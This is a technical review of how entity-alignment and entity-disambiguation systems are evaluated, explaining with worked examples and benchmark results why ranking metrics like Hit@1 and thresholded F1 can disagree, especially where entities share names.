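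The paper's accuracy figures are less reliable than its F1 scores. BERT-INT's precision and recall on DW-HN29K imply an accuracy of about 0.60, but the paper reports 0.626. ChatEA's imply 0.91, but the paper reports 0.956. The other matchers' accuracy figures are consistent with their precision and recall, as are all the F1 scores.

Jang and colleagues attribute HLMEA's F1 to its awareness of structure and its Hit@1 to its reliance on names. Neither trait can explain both results. The difference has more to do with what the two metrics measure.

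### One threshold for every query

Hit@1 depends only on the order of the scores within each query. If a matcher added 0.2 to every score for one query and subtracted 0.3 from every score for another, Hit@1 would stay the same, but F1 could change a great deal because the same decision threshold applies to every query.

Suppose a matcher gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Query | True match | Namesake |
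|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet*, the film | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Jim Jones, a politician | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Memories", a recording | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The true match always ranks first, so Hit@1 is 1. But a threshold low enough to accept the right "Memories" also accepts the wrong *Romeo and Juliet* and the wrong Jim Jones. A threshold of 0.71 gives three true positives and two false positives, for an F1 of 6/8 = 0.75, the highest F1 possible at any threshold.

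The same calculation works for any number of queries. Let there be n queries, each with one true match just above one namesake, and let the score levels differ enough that no two queries overlap. A threshold that accepts k true matches also accepts at least the k − 1 namesakes that score higher than the last of them. It misses n − k matches, so the highest F1 for that k is

2k / (2k + (k − 1) + (n − k)) = 2k / (2k + n − 1).

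This grows with k, so the best threshold accepts every true match. Setting k = n gives

best F1 = 2n / (3n − 1).

For two queries, that is 0.80. For ten it is 0.69, and as the number of queries grows it approaches 2/3, the score a matcher would get by answering yes to every pair when half the pairs are positive. A matcher can therefore rank every query perfectly and still be almost useless for deciding which pairs to merge.

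Score levels can differ for reasons unrelated to whether the pair matches. One entity may have thirty triples in each graph and another only three, or the two graphs may spell one name identically and another differently. What matters is the size of these differences compared with the gap between a true match and its namesake. Suppose the levels follow a bell curve and the gap is the same for every query. The best F1 then depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation of the levels:

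| Gap ÷ standard deviation | Hit@1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Psychologists call this ratio d′ (d-prime) and estimate it from the shares of positives and negatives that get a yes. BERT-INT accepts 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, for a d′ of about 0.75. HLMEA accepts 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, for a d′ of about 2.1. Real scores won't follow the bell curve exactly, but the estimates show how much better HLMEA separates positives from negatives when all queries share one threshold.

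Jang and colleagues give a similar explanation for BERT-INT. They write that its scores for true matches and namesakes are nearly identical, so no global threshold can separate them, although the true match often still scores higher.

### What a Hit@1 of 0.934 shows

The high Hit@1 is some evidence that BERT-INT does more than compare names. When a true match and a namesake both have the query's name, a name-only matcher that breaks ties at random is right half the time.

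On DW-HN29K it would do worse than that. The test has only slightly more same-name negatives than positives, so if every query has at least one in the pool, nearly all have exactly one. About 82% of the true matches share the query's name, so they would tie with the same-name negative and rank first half the time. The other 18% have a different name and would rank below the negative, which gives a Hit@1 of about 0.41.

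Tie-breaking also affects the score. Some evaluation programs rank the true match by counting only the candidates that score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a success. A name-only matcher would then get 0.82. That is still below BERT-INT's 0.934, so BERT-INT must be using its descriptions or triples to put many true matches slightly ahead.

The same argument is weaker for DY-HN27K, where BERT-INT has a Hit@1 of 0.897. Every positive there shares a name, so a name-only matcher would score about 0.5 or less if ties were broken at random, but 1.0 if they counted as successes. Jang and colleagues report no name-only baseline for either pool, but running one would show how their program treats ties.

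Even a genuine 0.934 only applies to queries whose true match is in the pool. If the right *Romeo and Juliet* is removed, its namesake probably moves up to first place with almost the same score. Hit@1 doesn't measure this error, because a query without a true match has no right answer to rank.

### How a matcher can decide well and rank badly

HLMEA has the opposite problem. To rank first in a pool of 29,718, a true match must score higher than 29,717 other candidates, so even a tiny error rate can keep it from ranking first. If one wrong candidate in 1,000 scores higher than the true match, about 30 rank above it. At one in 10,000, about three still do, and if the errors are independent, the true match ranks first for only 5% of queries. On the same assumption, a Hit@1 of 0.669 requires an error rate of about one in 74,000.

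The yes-or-no test hardly measures errors of this kind, because nearly all its negatives are namesakes and it contains almost none of the unrelated entries that fill most of the ranking pool. A matcher could be good at separating the film from the ballet and still occasionally give an irrelevant entry a high score.

Filtering can also remove the true match before the final comparison, and no later stage can restore it. HLMEA already ranked poorly on DW-15K, without the added namesakes, with a Hit@1 of 0.842 compared with 0.899 for the name-only bi-encoder. The true match was missing from its first ten candidates for 6.9% of queries, compared with 0.5% for BERT-INT. The new pool is nearly three times as large as DW-15K's pool of 10,500 candidates and contains namesakes, so a further fall is unsurprising. Jang and colleagues don't report how many true matches the filter removes and how many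 the final selection misses.

The reversal also depends on the dataset. On DY-HN27K, BERT-INT is slightly ahead on both metrics, with a Hit@1 of 0.897 against 0.872 and an F1 of 0.717 against 0.705.

### Names in different scripts

BERT-INT's low F1 is hard to repair because Jang and colleagues had already tuned its threshold on held-out pairs. Sometimes, though, a bad result is mostly due to a misplaced threshold. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the threshold was misplaced and the model had also become worse at telling pairs apart.

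Gopal and colleagues gave language models two names and asked whether both belonged to the same person. Each of the 601 positive pairs combines a person's usual name in Wikidata with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Each also has a negative counterpart in which the second name belongs to someone else, nearly always with the same occupation. All the names are written in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, so the researchers could change the script without changing the question or the people.

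When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recognised 35.1% of the positive pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% of those in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the negatives in both scripts. On a second set of 374 pairs in Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script, it recognised 5.3% of the positives and rejected all the negatives.

The model scores a pair by subtracting the strength of "no" from the strength of "yes", and it answers yes when the score is above zero. Gopal and colleagues judged the scores without that cut-off by using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.925 for the Malayalam names, so the scores were mostly in the right order even though nearly all of them were below zero.

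Unlike Hit@1, AUROC compares scores from different queries. In the invented example with three titles, Hit@1 is 1 but AUROC is 0.67, because the correct "Memories" scores lower than two namesakes from other queries. A high AUROC therefore means moving the threshold can help.

Gopal and colleagues moved it by adding one constant to every score, which they chose on a separate set of pairs. These are the results for Marathi questions about Devanagari names, on 120 people held out for testing:

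| | Positives accepted | Negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 | 0.11 |
| With the constant added | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 | 0.87 |

(F1 follows from the other columns, with equal numbers of positives and negatives.)

The model distinguishes the pairs equally well in both rows, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Someone who saw only the first F1 would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about these names.

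Part of the failure remains after the correction because some pairs are in the wrong order, which no constant can change. In the Malayalam experiment, AUROC was 0.990 with both names in Latin letters and 0.925 with both in Malayalam. A negative pair outscored a positive one in 1% of comparisons in Latin letters and 7.5% in Malayalam. For the 601 pairs with Marathi questions, switching to Devanagari lowered AUROC by 0.037, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.049.

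Mixing scripts can shift a model's scores without improving its ranking. With Hindi questions, Qwen recognised 41.1% of the positive pairs when both names were in Latin letters, and 52.2% when the first was in Latin letters and the second in Devanagari. Gopal and colleagues found that the ranking was no better in the mixed-script case. Each combination of scripts seems to have its own score level, so a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

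F1 at a default threshold can be misleading. For Devanagari names with Marathi questions, Google's small Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of positives but also 74.8% of negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.69, only just above the 0.67 from always answering yes. Qwen's F1 on the same pairs was about 0.16. But Qwen separated positives from negatives better, with a d′ of about 1.5 compared with about 0.7 for Gemma. Its threshold was in a much worse place.

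The original negatives were also fairly easy to reject from the names alone. A classifier using five measures of name similarity reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933 on the held-out pairs, better than Qwen's corrected score of 0.879. Gopal and colleagues then rebuilt the negatives so that their names looked about as similar as those in the positives. The name-similarity classifier fell to 0.796, while a classifier using Qwen's internal activations reached 0.908. This is evidence that Qwen represents more about these people than how similar their names are. However, close matches were available for only 25 of the 120 test items, and familiarity with certain spellings could still contribute to the result.

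### Ranking and matching medical terms

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes, such as diseases or body parts, and arranges them in a hierarchy. Medical databases use different ontologies, so researchers need to find the classes that mean the same thing. He, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced the Bio-ML benchmark for this task in *Machine Learning-Friendly Biomedical Datasets for Equivalence and Subsumption Ontology Matching*, and scored each system by both ranking and F1.

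In the ranking test, called local ranking, a system orders 101 candidates for each class. One is the true match, 50 have labels that share distinctive word fragments with it, and 50 are its neighbours in the hierarchy. Random classes fill the remaining places only if there are too few of either kind. In the F1 test, called global matching, the system searches both ontologies and produces a complete list of matches.

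The two tests gave conflicting results from the start. One task matches tumour classes in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, with those in NCIT, the thesaurus of the US National Cancer Institute. BERTMap, which fine-tunes BERT to recognise synonyms, ranked the true match first for 93.9% of classes. EditSim, which only measures how many letters separate two labels, did so for 87.6%. Yet EditSim had the highest F1 of the four systems tested, 0.759 against BERTMap's 0.711, because BERTMap found more of the true matches but also proposed many more wrong ones.

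LogMap, an older system based on words and logic, ranked poorly but decided well on a disease-matching task. Its Hits@1 was 0.364, while its F1 was 0.773 and its precision 0.918. The ranking test measures only LogMap's scores for individual pairs, but LogMap produces its final list after further steps that add related matches and remove logical conflicts.

The disagreement persists in recent results. In *GenOM*, Song, Chen and Schmidt (2026) compare BERTMap with BERTMapLt, a lighter version without the fine-tuning, on the current edition of the tumour task. BERTMap has the higher Hits@1 (0.928 against 0.859), but BERTMapLt has the higher F1 (0.752 against 0.643). GenOM, which uses a language model to write a definition of each class before comparing classes, scores higher than both on each measure, with a Hits@1 of 0.936 and an F1 of 0.774.

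Bio-ML is now part of a yearly contest, and *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two tests. The table below shows results for matching body parts in SNOMED CT with those in FMA, an ontology of human anatomy. The figures for Matcha come from *Matcha results in OAEI 2025* (Silva, Faria and colleagues, 2025), those for BioSTransMatch from *BioSTransMatch Results @ OAEI 2025* (Menad, Abdeddaïm and Soualmia, 2025), and the other two from Song and colleagues.

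| System | Hits@1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.502 | 0.641 |
| BERTMap | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.662 | 0.790 |
| BERTMapLt | 0.865 | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.785 |
| BioSTransMatch | 0.730 | 0.231 | 0.613 | 0.336 |

Matcha has the best ranking of the four but comes third on F1, because its final list contains only half of the true matches. For the ranking test, it gives each candidate the highest score from any of its matching methods. Even weak evidence can therefore put the true match ahead of 100 rivals, but a match has to meet a stricter standard to be included in the final list.

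BioSTransMatch proposes too many matches. Its precision and recall imply that it proposed about 2.7 matches for every one in the answer key. For each SNOMED class, it takes the FMA class with the highest similarity and keeps the pair if the similarity is at least 0.75. But at least two-thirds of the SNOMED classes should have been left unmatched, because the task He and colleagues built had 24,182 SNOMED classes and only 7,256 matches in the answer key. The ranking test doesn't include the classes that have no match. Menad and colleagues conclude that their system ranks well but still struggles to identify exact equivalences, and they suggest looking for an alternative to taking the highest score.

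He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DeepOnto*, used BERTMap to link 984 health topics from the website of Britain's National Health Service to an ontology of diseases. Aspirin is a drug, so it has no counterpart in that ontology, but BERTMap linked it to aspirin-induced respiratory disease. That may well have been the closest candidate available, and a ranking test could not count it as a mistake.

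The same project shows how sensitive decisions can be to a threshold. Three medical experts judged the links that BERTMap produced. Raising the threshold from 0.995 to 0.999 increased precision from 0.805 to 0.922 and lowered recall from 0.883 to 0.820. So many scores were close to 1 that a change of 0.004 removed more than half of the wrong links.

An incomplete answer key can also lower F1, because a correct match that is missing from the key counts as a false positive. He and colleagues suggest that when many good systems rank well but have a low F1 on the same task, the key probably has gaps. When only one system does, they would look for the problem in how it searches for and filters candidates.

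F1 scores are also harder to compare when thresholds are chosen in different ways. Song and colleagues set GenOM's thresholds on the tumour task and kept them for the other four, which is closer to how people would use it on new data. They suspect some of the competing results come from settings tuned for each task.

Some of the best systems have no ranking score. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LogMapLLM, a version of LogMap that consults a language model about uncertain pairs, had the highest F1 on the tumour task in the 2025 contest, 0.782. Song and colleagues list no Hits@1 for it or the other LogMap versions, so anyone who sorted their table by Hits@1 would overlook them.

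### Which metric to use

Hits@1 suits tasks where a match almost certainly exists and the matcher only has to find it. A curator who needs the FMA class for a muscle can check the first suggestion and reject it if it is wrong. If the curator sees a shortlist, Hits@5 or Hits@10 is more informative. The test's candidate pool should be as large as the one used in practice, because ranking a match first among 101 classes is much easier than among tens of thousands.

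A matcher used for automatic merging must also be able to return no match. Its test should include queries with no true match, and evaluators should fix the threshold before seeing the results. F1 is reasonable if a missed match and a wrong merge are about equally harmful, although a high share of positive pairs raises it. Precision and specificity matter more where a wrong merge would be hard to undo. Reporting AUROC as well helps show whether a poor result comes from the threshold or from the scores themselves.

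Namesakes can reverse the correct decision when a matcher accepts its top-ranked candidate only if it scores well above the second. If the pool contains both the right *Romeo and Juliet* and a namesake, their scores are close and the rule rejects the correct match. If the right one is missing, the namesake scores far above everything else and the rule accepts it. Allowing each entry only one partner works better, because the play in one graph can be paired with the play in the other before the film is, but this only helps if both graphs contain the play.

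Another option is to use one program to find candidates and a second to judge them, as HELEA does. On DW-HN29K, adding the language model to the retriever raised F1 by more than 11 points but Hit@1 by only one, so the second stage would hardly seem worthwhile if it were judged by ranking alone.

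## Entity alignment with dissimilar or hidden names

Before anyone added same-name negatives to alignment benchmarks, researchers measured how much models depend on names by testing them on true matches with dissimilar names or by removing the names. Both changes usually lower the scores, but only part of the drop comes from the names.

### Testing on the least similar names

DBP15K, one of the most widely used alignment benchmarks, has three parts, each of which matches 15,000 entries in the English DBpedia with entries in the Chinese, Japanese or French edition. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Evaluating Attributes, Values, and Structures for Entity Alignment*, found that name matching could recover 60–80% of these matches. The matches come from Wikipedia's links between language editions, which editors create by relying heavily on translated titles. Liu and colleagues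 consider scores on such data too optimistic, because in practice people have often aligned the easy pairs already and need a model for the rest.

A name-only baseline that translates the names into English and compares them with BERT beat most of the models that did not use names. On a larger dataset that aligns DBpedia with YAGO, it ranked the true match first for 99.85% of queries. The names are identical in 77.6% of that dataset's pairs, and the other pairs can differ by as little as a period, as in "George B. Rodney" and "George B Rodney".

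For their hard setting, Liu and colleagues tested models on the 60% of pairs whose names BERT found least similar. They drew the training pairs (30% of the total) and the validation pairs (10%) from the remainder. They did this only for DBP15K, because the datasets that align DBpedia with Wikidata and YAGO contain too few pairs with very different names. The table shows Hits@1 for some of the models:

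| Model | Uses names | Chinese, regular | Chinese, hard | French, regular | French, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-only baseline | yes | 0.604 | 0.384 | 0.874 | 0.790 |
| RDGCN | yes | 0.708 | 0.604 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
| AttrGNN | yes | 0.796 | 0.662 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| GCN-Align | no | 0.413 | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| MuGNN | no | 0.494 | 0.406 | 0.495 | 0.407 |
| BootEA | no | 0.629 | 0.513 | 0.653 | 0.513 |

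Most of the baseline's drop can be predicted from its score on the full dataset. If a name matcher finds a share h of all the matches, including every pair in the most similar 40%, it finds (h − 0.4)/0.6 of the rest. This formula gives 0.34 for Chinese, 0.58 for Japanese and 0.79 for French, close to the actual scores of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.79. The French hard set is still easy for a name matcher because most of its names, though the least similar in the dataset, are similar enough to match.

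Models that don't use names also did worse in the hard setting. The five that Liu and colleagues tested lost an average of 7.7 points for Chinese, 8.3 for Japanese and 9.4 for French, where the name-only baseline lost less. Weaker name evidence can't explain these losses, so pairs with dissimilar names must be harder in other ways too, or the models must learn less about them in training. Only the additional loss of models that use names is evidence that they rely on names. For Chinese, this additional loss is about three points for RDGCN and six for AttrGNN, out of total losses of 10 and 13.

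The training pairs came from the 40% of pairs with the most similar names, so they became easier as the test pairs became harder. They provide little training signal for matching entities whose names differ. Results in the hard setting therefore combine this effect with the difficulty of the test pairs.

Liu and colleagues designed AttrGNN, which compares names, text values, numbers and relations separately and then averages the four similarities. On the Chinese hard set, the text values and the relations were each about as useful as the names. For example, the name-only baseline failed to match the two entries for the US state of Georgia. The English entry is named "Georgia (U.S. state)", while the Chinese name translates as "Georgia", which is also the name of a country. AttrGNN found the match through shared values such as the postal abbreviation GA and the state's rank by area.

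### Training on pairs with similar names

Companies face the same mismatch between training pairs and the pairs they still need to match. According to *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment*, the matches that experts labelled between two medical graphs at Tencent mostly had similar names and many attributes. One graph came from medical reference works, and the other from the infoboxes of Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. The resulting benchmark, MED-BBK-9K, has 9,162 matches.

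To imitate the experts' choices, the researchers gave each pair 4 points for identical names, 3 for similar names and 1 if there was no valid name to compare. They scored the number of attributes in the same way and trained on the pairs with the most points. They also cut the training pairs from 20% of the matches to 2%. On the medical graphs, Hits@1 fell from 0.306 to 0.158 for RDGCN and from 0.307 to 0.004 for BootEA.

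BootEA's collapse probably has little to do with names. On a dataset from DBpedia and Wikidata, its Hits@1 was just as low (0.026) when the researchers trained it on a random 2% of the matches. They also ran an experiment on this dataset that kept the training share at 20% and changed only the choice of pairs:

| Model | Training pairs | Identical names | Close names | No valid name | All test pairs |
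|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDGCN | random | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.305 | 0.629 |
| RDGCN | name-biased | 0.966 | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.362 |
| BootEA | random | 0.868 | 0.902 | 0.753 | 0.818 |
| BootEA | name-biased | 0.871 | 0.903 | 0.535 | 0.645 |

The last column exaggerates the harm to RDGCN, because moving same-name pairs into the training set also removes them from the test. Judging from the scores, about a third of all pairs have identical names, but only about 6% of the test pairs do after the biased selection. This change alone would lower RDGCN's Hits@1 from 0.629 to about 0.49. The rest of the drop comes from worse performance on pairs without a valid name.

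BootEA lost 22 points on those pairs, although it doesn't use names. The pairs with similar names seem to differ from the others in more than their names, as in the hard setting of Liu and colleagues. A team that labels only the obvious matches would therefore get a worse model even if it hid the names during training.

### A dataset with fewer similar names

Chaurasiya, Surisetty and colleagues (2022) avoided the mismatch in *Entity Alignment For Knowledge Graphs* by sampling a new dataset and drawing both training and test pairs from it. The researchers, who worked at Mastercard, give the example of two debit cards that belong to one person but whose numbers have nothing in common.

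The new dataset contains 15,000 English–French pairs sampled from DBpedia. Pairs with more similar names, as measured with BERT, were more likely to be dropped. To keep the structure of the graphs roughly the same, the sampling was done separately within groups of entities that had similar numbers of connections. A name-only BERT baseline has a Hits@1 of 0.69 on the ordinary English–French dataset and 0.57 on the new one, so names are less useful but still enough to find more than half the matches.

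| Model | Ordinary dataset | Low-name-bias dataset | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrE | 0.453 | 0.388 | 6.5 | 14% |
| HGCN | 0.779 | 0.656 | 12.3 | 16% |
| RDGCN | 0.752 | 0.611 | 14.1 | 19% |

Chaurasiya and colleagues conclude that companies whose data have few similar names should prefer methods like AttrE, which lost the fewest points. The results don't support this advice, because AttrE started from a much lower score and is still 22 points behind RDGCN on the new dataset. All three models use names, so the comparison also lacks a control like the nameless models in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The new graphs have about 17% more relation triples than the old ones, which may have made up for some of the lost name evidence.

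### Hiding the names

Deleting the labels doesn't always hide the names. The web address that identifies an entity in DBpedia or YAGO usually contains its name, as in "Barack_Obama", whereas Wikidata uses codes (his is Q76). Leone, Huber and colleagues pointed out in *A Critical Re-evaluation of Neural Methods for Entity Alignment* (2022) that RDGCN reads names from these addresses. They called this an unfair trick and replaced the addresses with meaningless ones.

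They also tested BERT-INT on the DBpedia–Wikidata dataset from which Sun and colleagues had deleted the labels. It found 19.7% of the matches, for an F1 of 0.319. When Jang and colleagues restored the labels, BERT-INT had a Hit@1 of 0.994 on DW-15K. The comparison is rough because F1 measures a list of matches and Hit@1 measures a ranking, but it suggests that BERT-INT depends heavily on readable labels.

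The data without labels still contained plenty of evidence. Paris+, an extension of a 2011 program that uses no neural network, had an F1 of 0.842 on that data. It gives the most weight to shared values that few other entities have.

In HELEA's code repository, Jang and colleagues report results for a version of their system that isn't given the entities' names. They trained its retriever on the triples alone. Some names may still appear in the triples, for instance as a person's birth name.

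| Test | Retriever, names visible | Retriever, names hidden | Both stages, names visible | Both stages, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW-15K, Hit@1 | 0.987 | 0.814 | 0.993 | 0.875 |
| DW-HN29K, F1 | 0.853 | 0.894 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| DY-15K, Hit@1 | 0.989 | 0.220 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| DY-HN27K, F1 | 0.638 (0.719 in the paper) | 0.737 | 0.932 | 0.905 |

Hiding the names lowers the retriever's score on DW-15K by 17 points. Names and triples fail on different queries, so a model that uses both does much better than a model that uses either alone. The name-only bi-encoder misses 10.1% of the true matches, and the retriever without names misses 18.6%. If these misses were independent, both models would miss the same match 1.9% of the time. The retriever that sees names and triples misses 1.3%.

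On DW-HN29K, hiding the names helps the retriever. Shared names are more common among the negatives in this dataset, so a retriever that treats them as evidence for a match makes more mistakes. Without the names, it has to compare the triples. Hiding the names barely helps the language model in the second stage, presumably because its prompt already includes a warning about namesakes.

The names in DY-HN27K are identical in every pair, so they can't favour the negatives. They can still make all the scores more alike and reduce the effect of differences in the triples. How much this matters is unclear. Hiding the names improves the retriever's F1 by ten points if the repository's figure for visible names is right, but by less than two if the paper's is.

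The fall in Hit@1 on DY-15K from 0.989 to 0.220 shows how much that benchmark depends on names. YAGO has fewer than nine triples per entity, and two footballers who were born in the same year and played for the same club may have nearly identical triples. A Hit@1 of 0.220 is still far better than chance, about 1 in 10,000, so the triples narrow down the candidates, but they often can't identify one entity among thousands. Two entities with the same name can be easier to tell apart, because a film and a ballet, for example, have different kinds of triples even when each has only a few.

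The language model can't repair this ranking because it sees only the retriever's first ten candidates. It raises Hit@1 from 0.220 to just 0.271.

When both stages are used, hiding the names lowers F1 on DY-HN27K by almost three points, even though comparing two identical names doesn't help determine whether the entities match. One possible reason is that a name lets the language model use facts about the entity that are missing from the triples. Another is that the retriever includes the right candidate in its top ten less often without names.

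### Benchmarks and real data

Some real graphs have no meaningful names. *Analysis of the Performance of Representation Learning Methods for Entity Alignment* (Raoufi, Happi Happi and colleagues, 2025) compares results on DBP15K with results on two such datasets. DOREMUS describes classical music in the catalogues of three French institutions, and AgroLD covers plant genes and proteins. Both use codes where DBpedia has names.

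| Program | DBP15K, French–English | DOREMUS | AgroLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-INT (Hit@1) | 0.993 | 0.479 | 0.211 |
| RDGCN (Hit@1) | 0.886 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |
| DLinker (F1) | not tested | 0.956 | 0.590 |

RDGCN fails almost completely when the names are codes. When Raoufi and colleagues gave it vectors made from the entities' descriptions instead of their names, its Hit@1 rose to 0.225 on DOREMUS and 0.072 on AgroLD. The missing names are therefore only part of the problem. The two graphs in AgroLD also differ greatly in size, and no matching entities have a neighbour in common, so RDGCN has little shared structure to use.

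DLinker, from the same research team, mainly looks for the longest sequence of characters that two descriptions share. It does far better on the real data than the neural models. Text comparison can therefore work well even where names are useless, as long as the program uses the right text. A plain string comparison may be the best tool for aligning these catalogues, although its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles two works with the same title.

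More than 80% of the entities in these two datasets have no match, and the usual evaluation leaves them out. When Raoufi and colleagues added every entity in the target graph to the candidate pool, BERT-INT's Hit@1 on DOREMUS fell from 0.479 to 0.371. Its F1, which equals Hit@1 in the usual evaluation, fell from 0.479 to 0.017. For F1, two entities counted as a match only if each was the other's top-ranked candidate, which rarely happened in the full graphs.

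Scores on the older benchmarks have kept rising. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *How do Language Models Reshape Entity Alignment?*, surveyed methods that use language models and found several with a Hits@1 above 0.98 on DBP15K. They attribute these scores to the models' deep understanding of meaning. The gains may instead come from newer models being better at recognising the same name in Chinese and English. The name-only baseline of Liu and colleagues scored 0.604 on that language pair, and rerunning it with a current language model would show how much of the progress comes from names.

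Chen and colleagues conclude that DBP15K can no longer distinguish between the best methods. They call for larger and noisier benchmarks that include ambiguous entities and specialised fields where surface features such as names are not enough to match entities.

### Why neither test covers namesakes

Suppose a matcher accepts every pair with identical names and, when the names differ, compares the triples and always decides correctly. It would get a perfect score on a test of true matches with different names, and an almost perfect score on DW-15K, where the pool contains hardly any namesakes. On DW-HN29K, its F1 would be hardly better than if it accepted every pair. Making the positives harder can't reveal this flaw, because the matcher only makes mistakes when two different things share a name.

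Hard positives show whether a model can find matches that a name comparison would miss, including pairs whose names share no words. To attribute a drop in performance to names, researchers also need to test models that don't use names and keep the training pairs the same.

Hiding the names tests how well a model can use other evidence, but not how much weight it gives that evidence when names are available. HELEA's retriever distinguishes namesakes better without names than with them, so its F1 of 0.894 without names overstates how well the version with names would do. Most users would still choose the version with names because it finds many more of the true matches in a large pool.

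A test that adds only same-name negatives can miss the opposite error, which is rejecting true matches because their names differ. The two entities in every positive pair in DY-HN27K share a name, so a matcher could reject all pairs with different names without missing a match. Testing for both errors requires positives with dissimilar names as well as same-name negatives, and the matcher must be given the names. Repeating the test with a version of the matcher trained without names then gives an estimate of how many mistakes the names cause.

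## Search and question answering about entities that share a name

When several people or things share a name, one is often much better known than the rest. Most questions that mention Napoleon are about the emperor, so a search program that always returns his article will usually be right, even if it ignores the rest of the question. Such a program combines the name with a popularity prior, an estimate of whom or what people usually mean by that name. This shortcut fails when someone asks which team Napoleon plays for, because the question is about a rugby player with the same name.

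The rugby question comes from the AmbER sets. Like ShadowLink, another dataset from 2021, they test programs on famous and less famous entities that share a name.

### The AmbER sets

Question-answering programs often work in two steps. A retriever finds relevant articles, usually in Wikipedia, and a second model reads the answer from them. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduces the AmbER sets (for "ambiguous entity retrieval") to test retrievers. One question asks what instrument Abe Lincoln plays, meaning a musician of that name who plays the trombone. BLINK, one of the retrievers tested, ranked the president's article first, the article on Nebraska fourth and the musician's article sixth.

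A retriever that answers a question about President Abraham Lincoln with the right page may simply be returning the most famous Abraham Lincoln, so each AmbER set covers several entities that share a name. Chen and colleagues collected names and nicknames shared by more than one Wikidata entity. The entity with the most Wikipedia page views in October 2019 is the head of its set, and the others are the tail. They dropped sets in which the head had less than a 10% lead in page views.

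The questions also had to be answerable, so Chen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, such as a person's instrument or a film's screenwriter, and discarded any kind of fact listed for more than one entity in the same set. If only one Abe Lincoln has an instrument listed, a question about Abe Lincoln's instrument must be about him. They used templates to turn each remaining fact into a question, a true and a false claim to check, and a short query made up of the name and the property. This produced about 79,000 queries in 2,093 sets of people and 5,237 sets of other things, such as Apple the company and Apple the band.

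Of the four retrievers, TF-IDF counts the words that a query and an article share and gives rare words more weight. DPR compares vectors. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers that rank articles by the entities they find in the question. The table shows Hit@1 for the questions:

| Retriever | People, head | People, tail | Things, head | Things, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.282 | 0.073 | 0.217 | 0.054 |
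| DPR | 0.196 | 0.079 | 0.492 | 0.222 |
| BLINK | 0.405 | 0.246 | 0.447 | 0.249 |
| Bootleg | 0.771 | 0.591 | 0.695 | 0.493 |

All four retrievers do better on the more popular entities (the head), and the difference tends to grow with the gap in popularity. TF-IDF shows this bias even though it isn't trained on which entities are popular. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because popular entities have longer articles, which contain more of the words in a query.

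A program that always returns the most famous bearer of a name would get every head question right and every tail question wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test such a program, but the scores they report imply that about 45% of the questions about people and 52% of those about things are head questions, so its Hit@1 would be about 0.45 and 0.52. Only Bootleg does better overall (0.672 and 0.598). The other three retrievers must therefore have problems besides a preference for famous namesakes.

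To separate confusion between namesakes from other failures, Chen and colleagues also counted how often a namesake's article ranked above the right one. For DPR, this happened on 2.6% of the head questions about people and 27.0% of the tail questions. But DPR failed to put the right article first on 92.1% of the tail questions, so in most of its failures no namesake ranked above the right article, and DPR often missed the subject altogether. Bootleg, the best retriever, failed on 40.9% of the tail questions. A namesake ranked above the right article on 28.7% of the tail questions, or about 70% of Bootleg's failures, which makes confusing namesakes its main weakness.

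The errors come mainly from retrieval, not from the model that reads the articles. When Chen and colleagues gave that model the right article, its F1 on questions about things was 0.851 for the head and 0.818 for the tail. With 20 articles chosen by DPR, the scores fell to 0.313 and 0.204.

Seven volunteers answered about 120 of the same questions by choosing among three articles about entities from one set. They picked the right article for every question about people and for 97.9% of those about things, compared with 79.6% and 73.1% for Bootleg. Some of the questions are unnatural because any nickname in Wikidata could form a set. For example, few people would ask what sport "The Big Cactus" played, even if they knew the nickname meant Shaquille O'Neal.

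### ShadowLink

Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues studied the same problem in entity linking in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021). They say that one entity overshadows another if the two share a name in text and the first is more common. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player overshadows Michael Jordan the scientist, and the linkers they tested linked the name to the player even in a sentence about machine learning.

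The test takes its groups of namesakes from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of a name. How common an entity is was measured by counting the links to its page from other Wikipedia pages. For each of 904 names, the test has one sentence or short passage about the most common entity (the Top half) and one about a less common entity (the Shadow half). The passages come from outside websites that Wikipedia cites, to reduce the chance that a linker had seen them in training.

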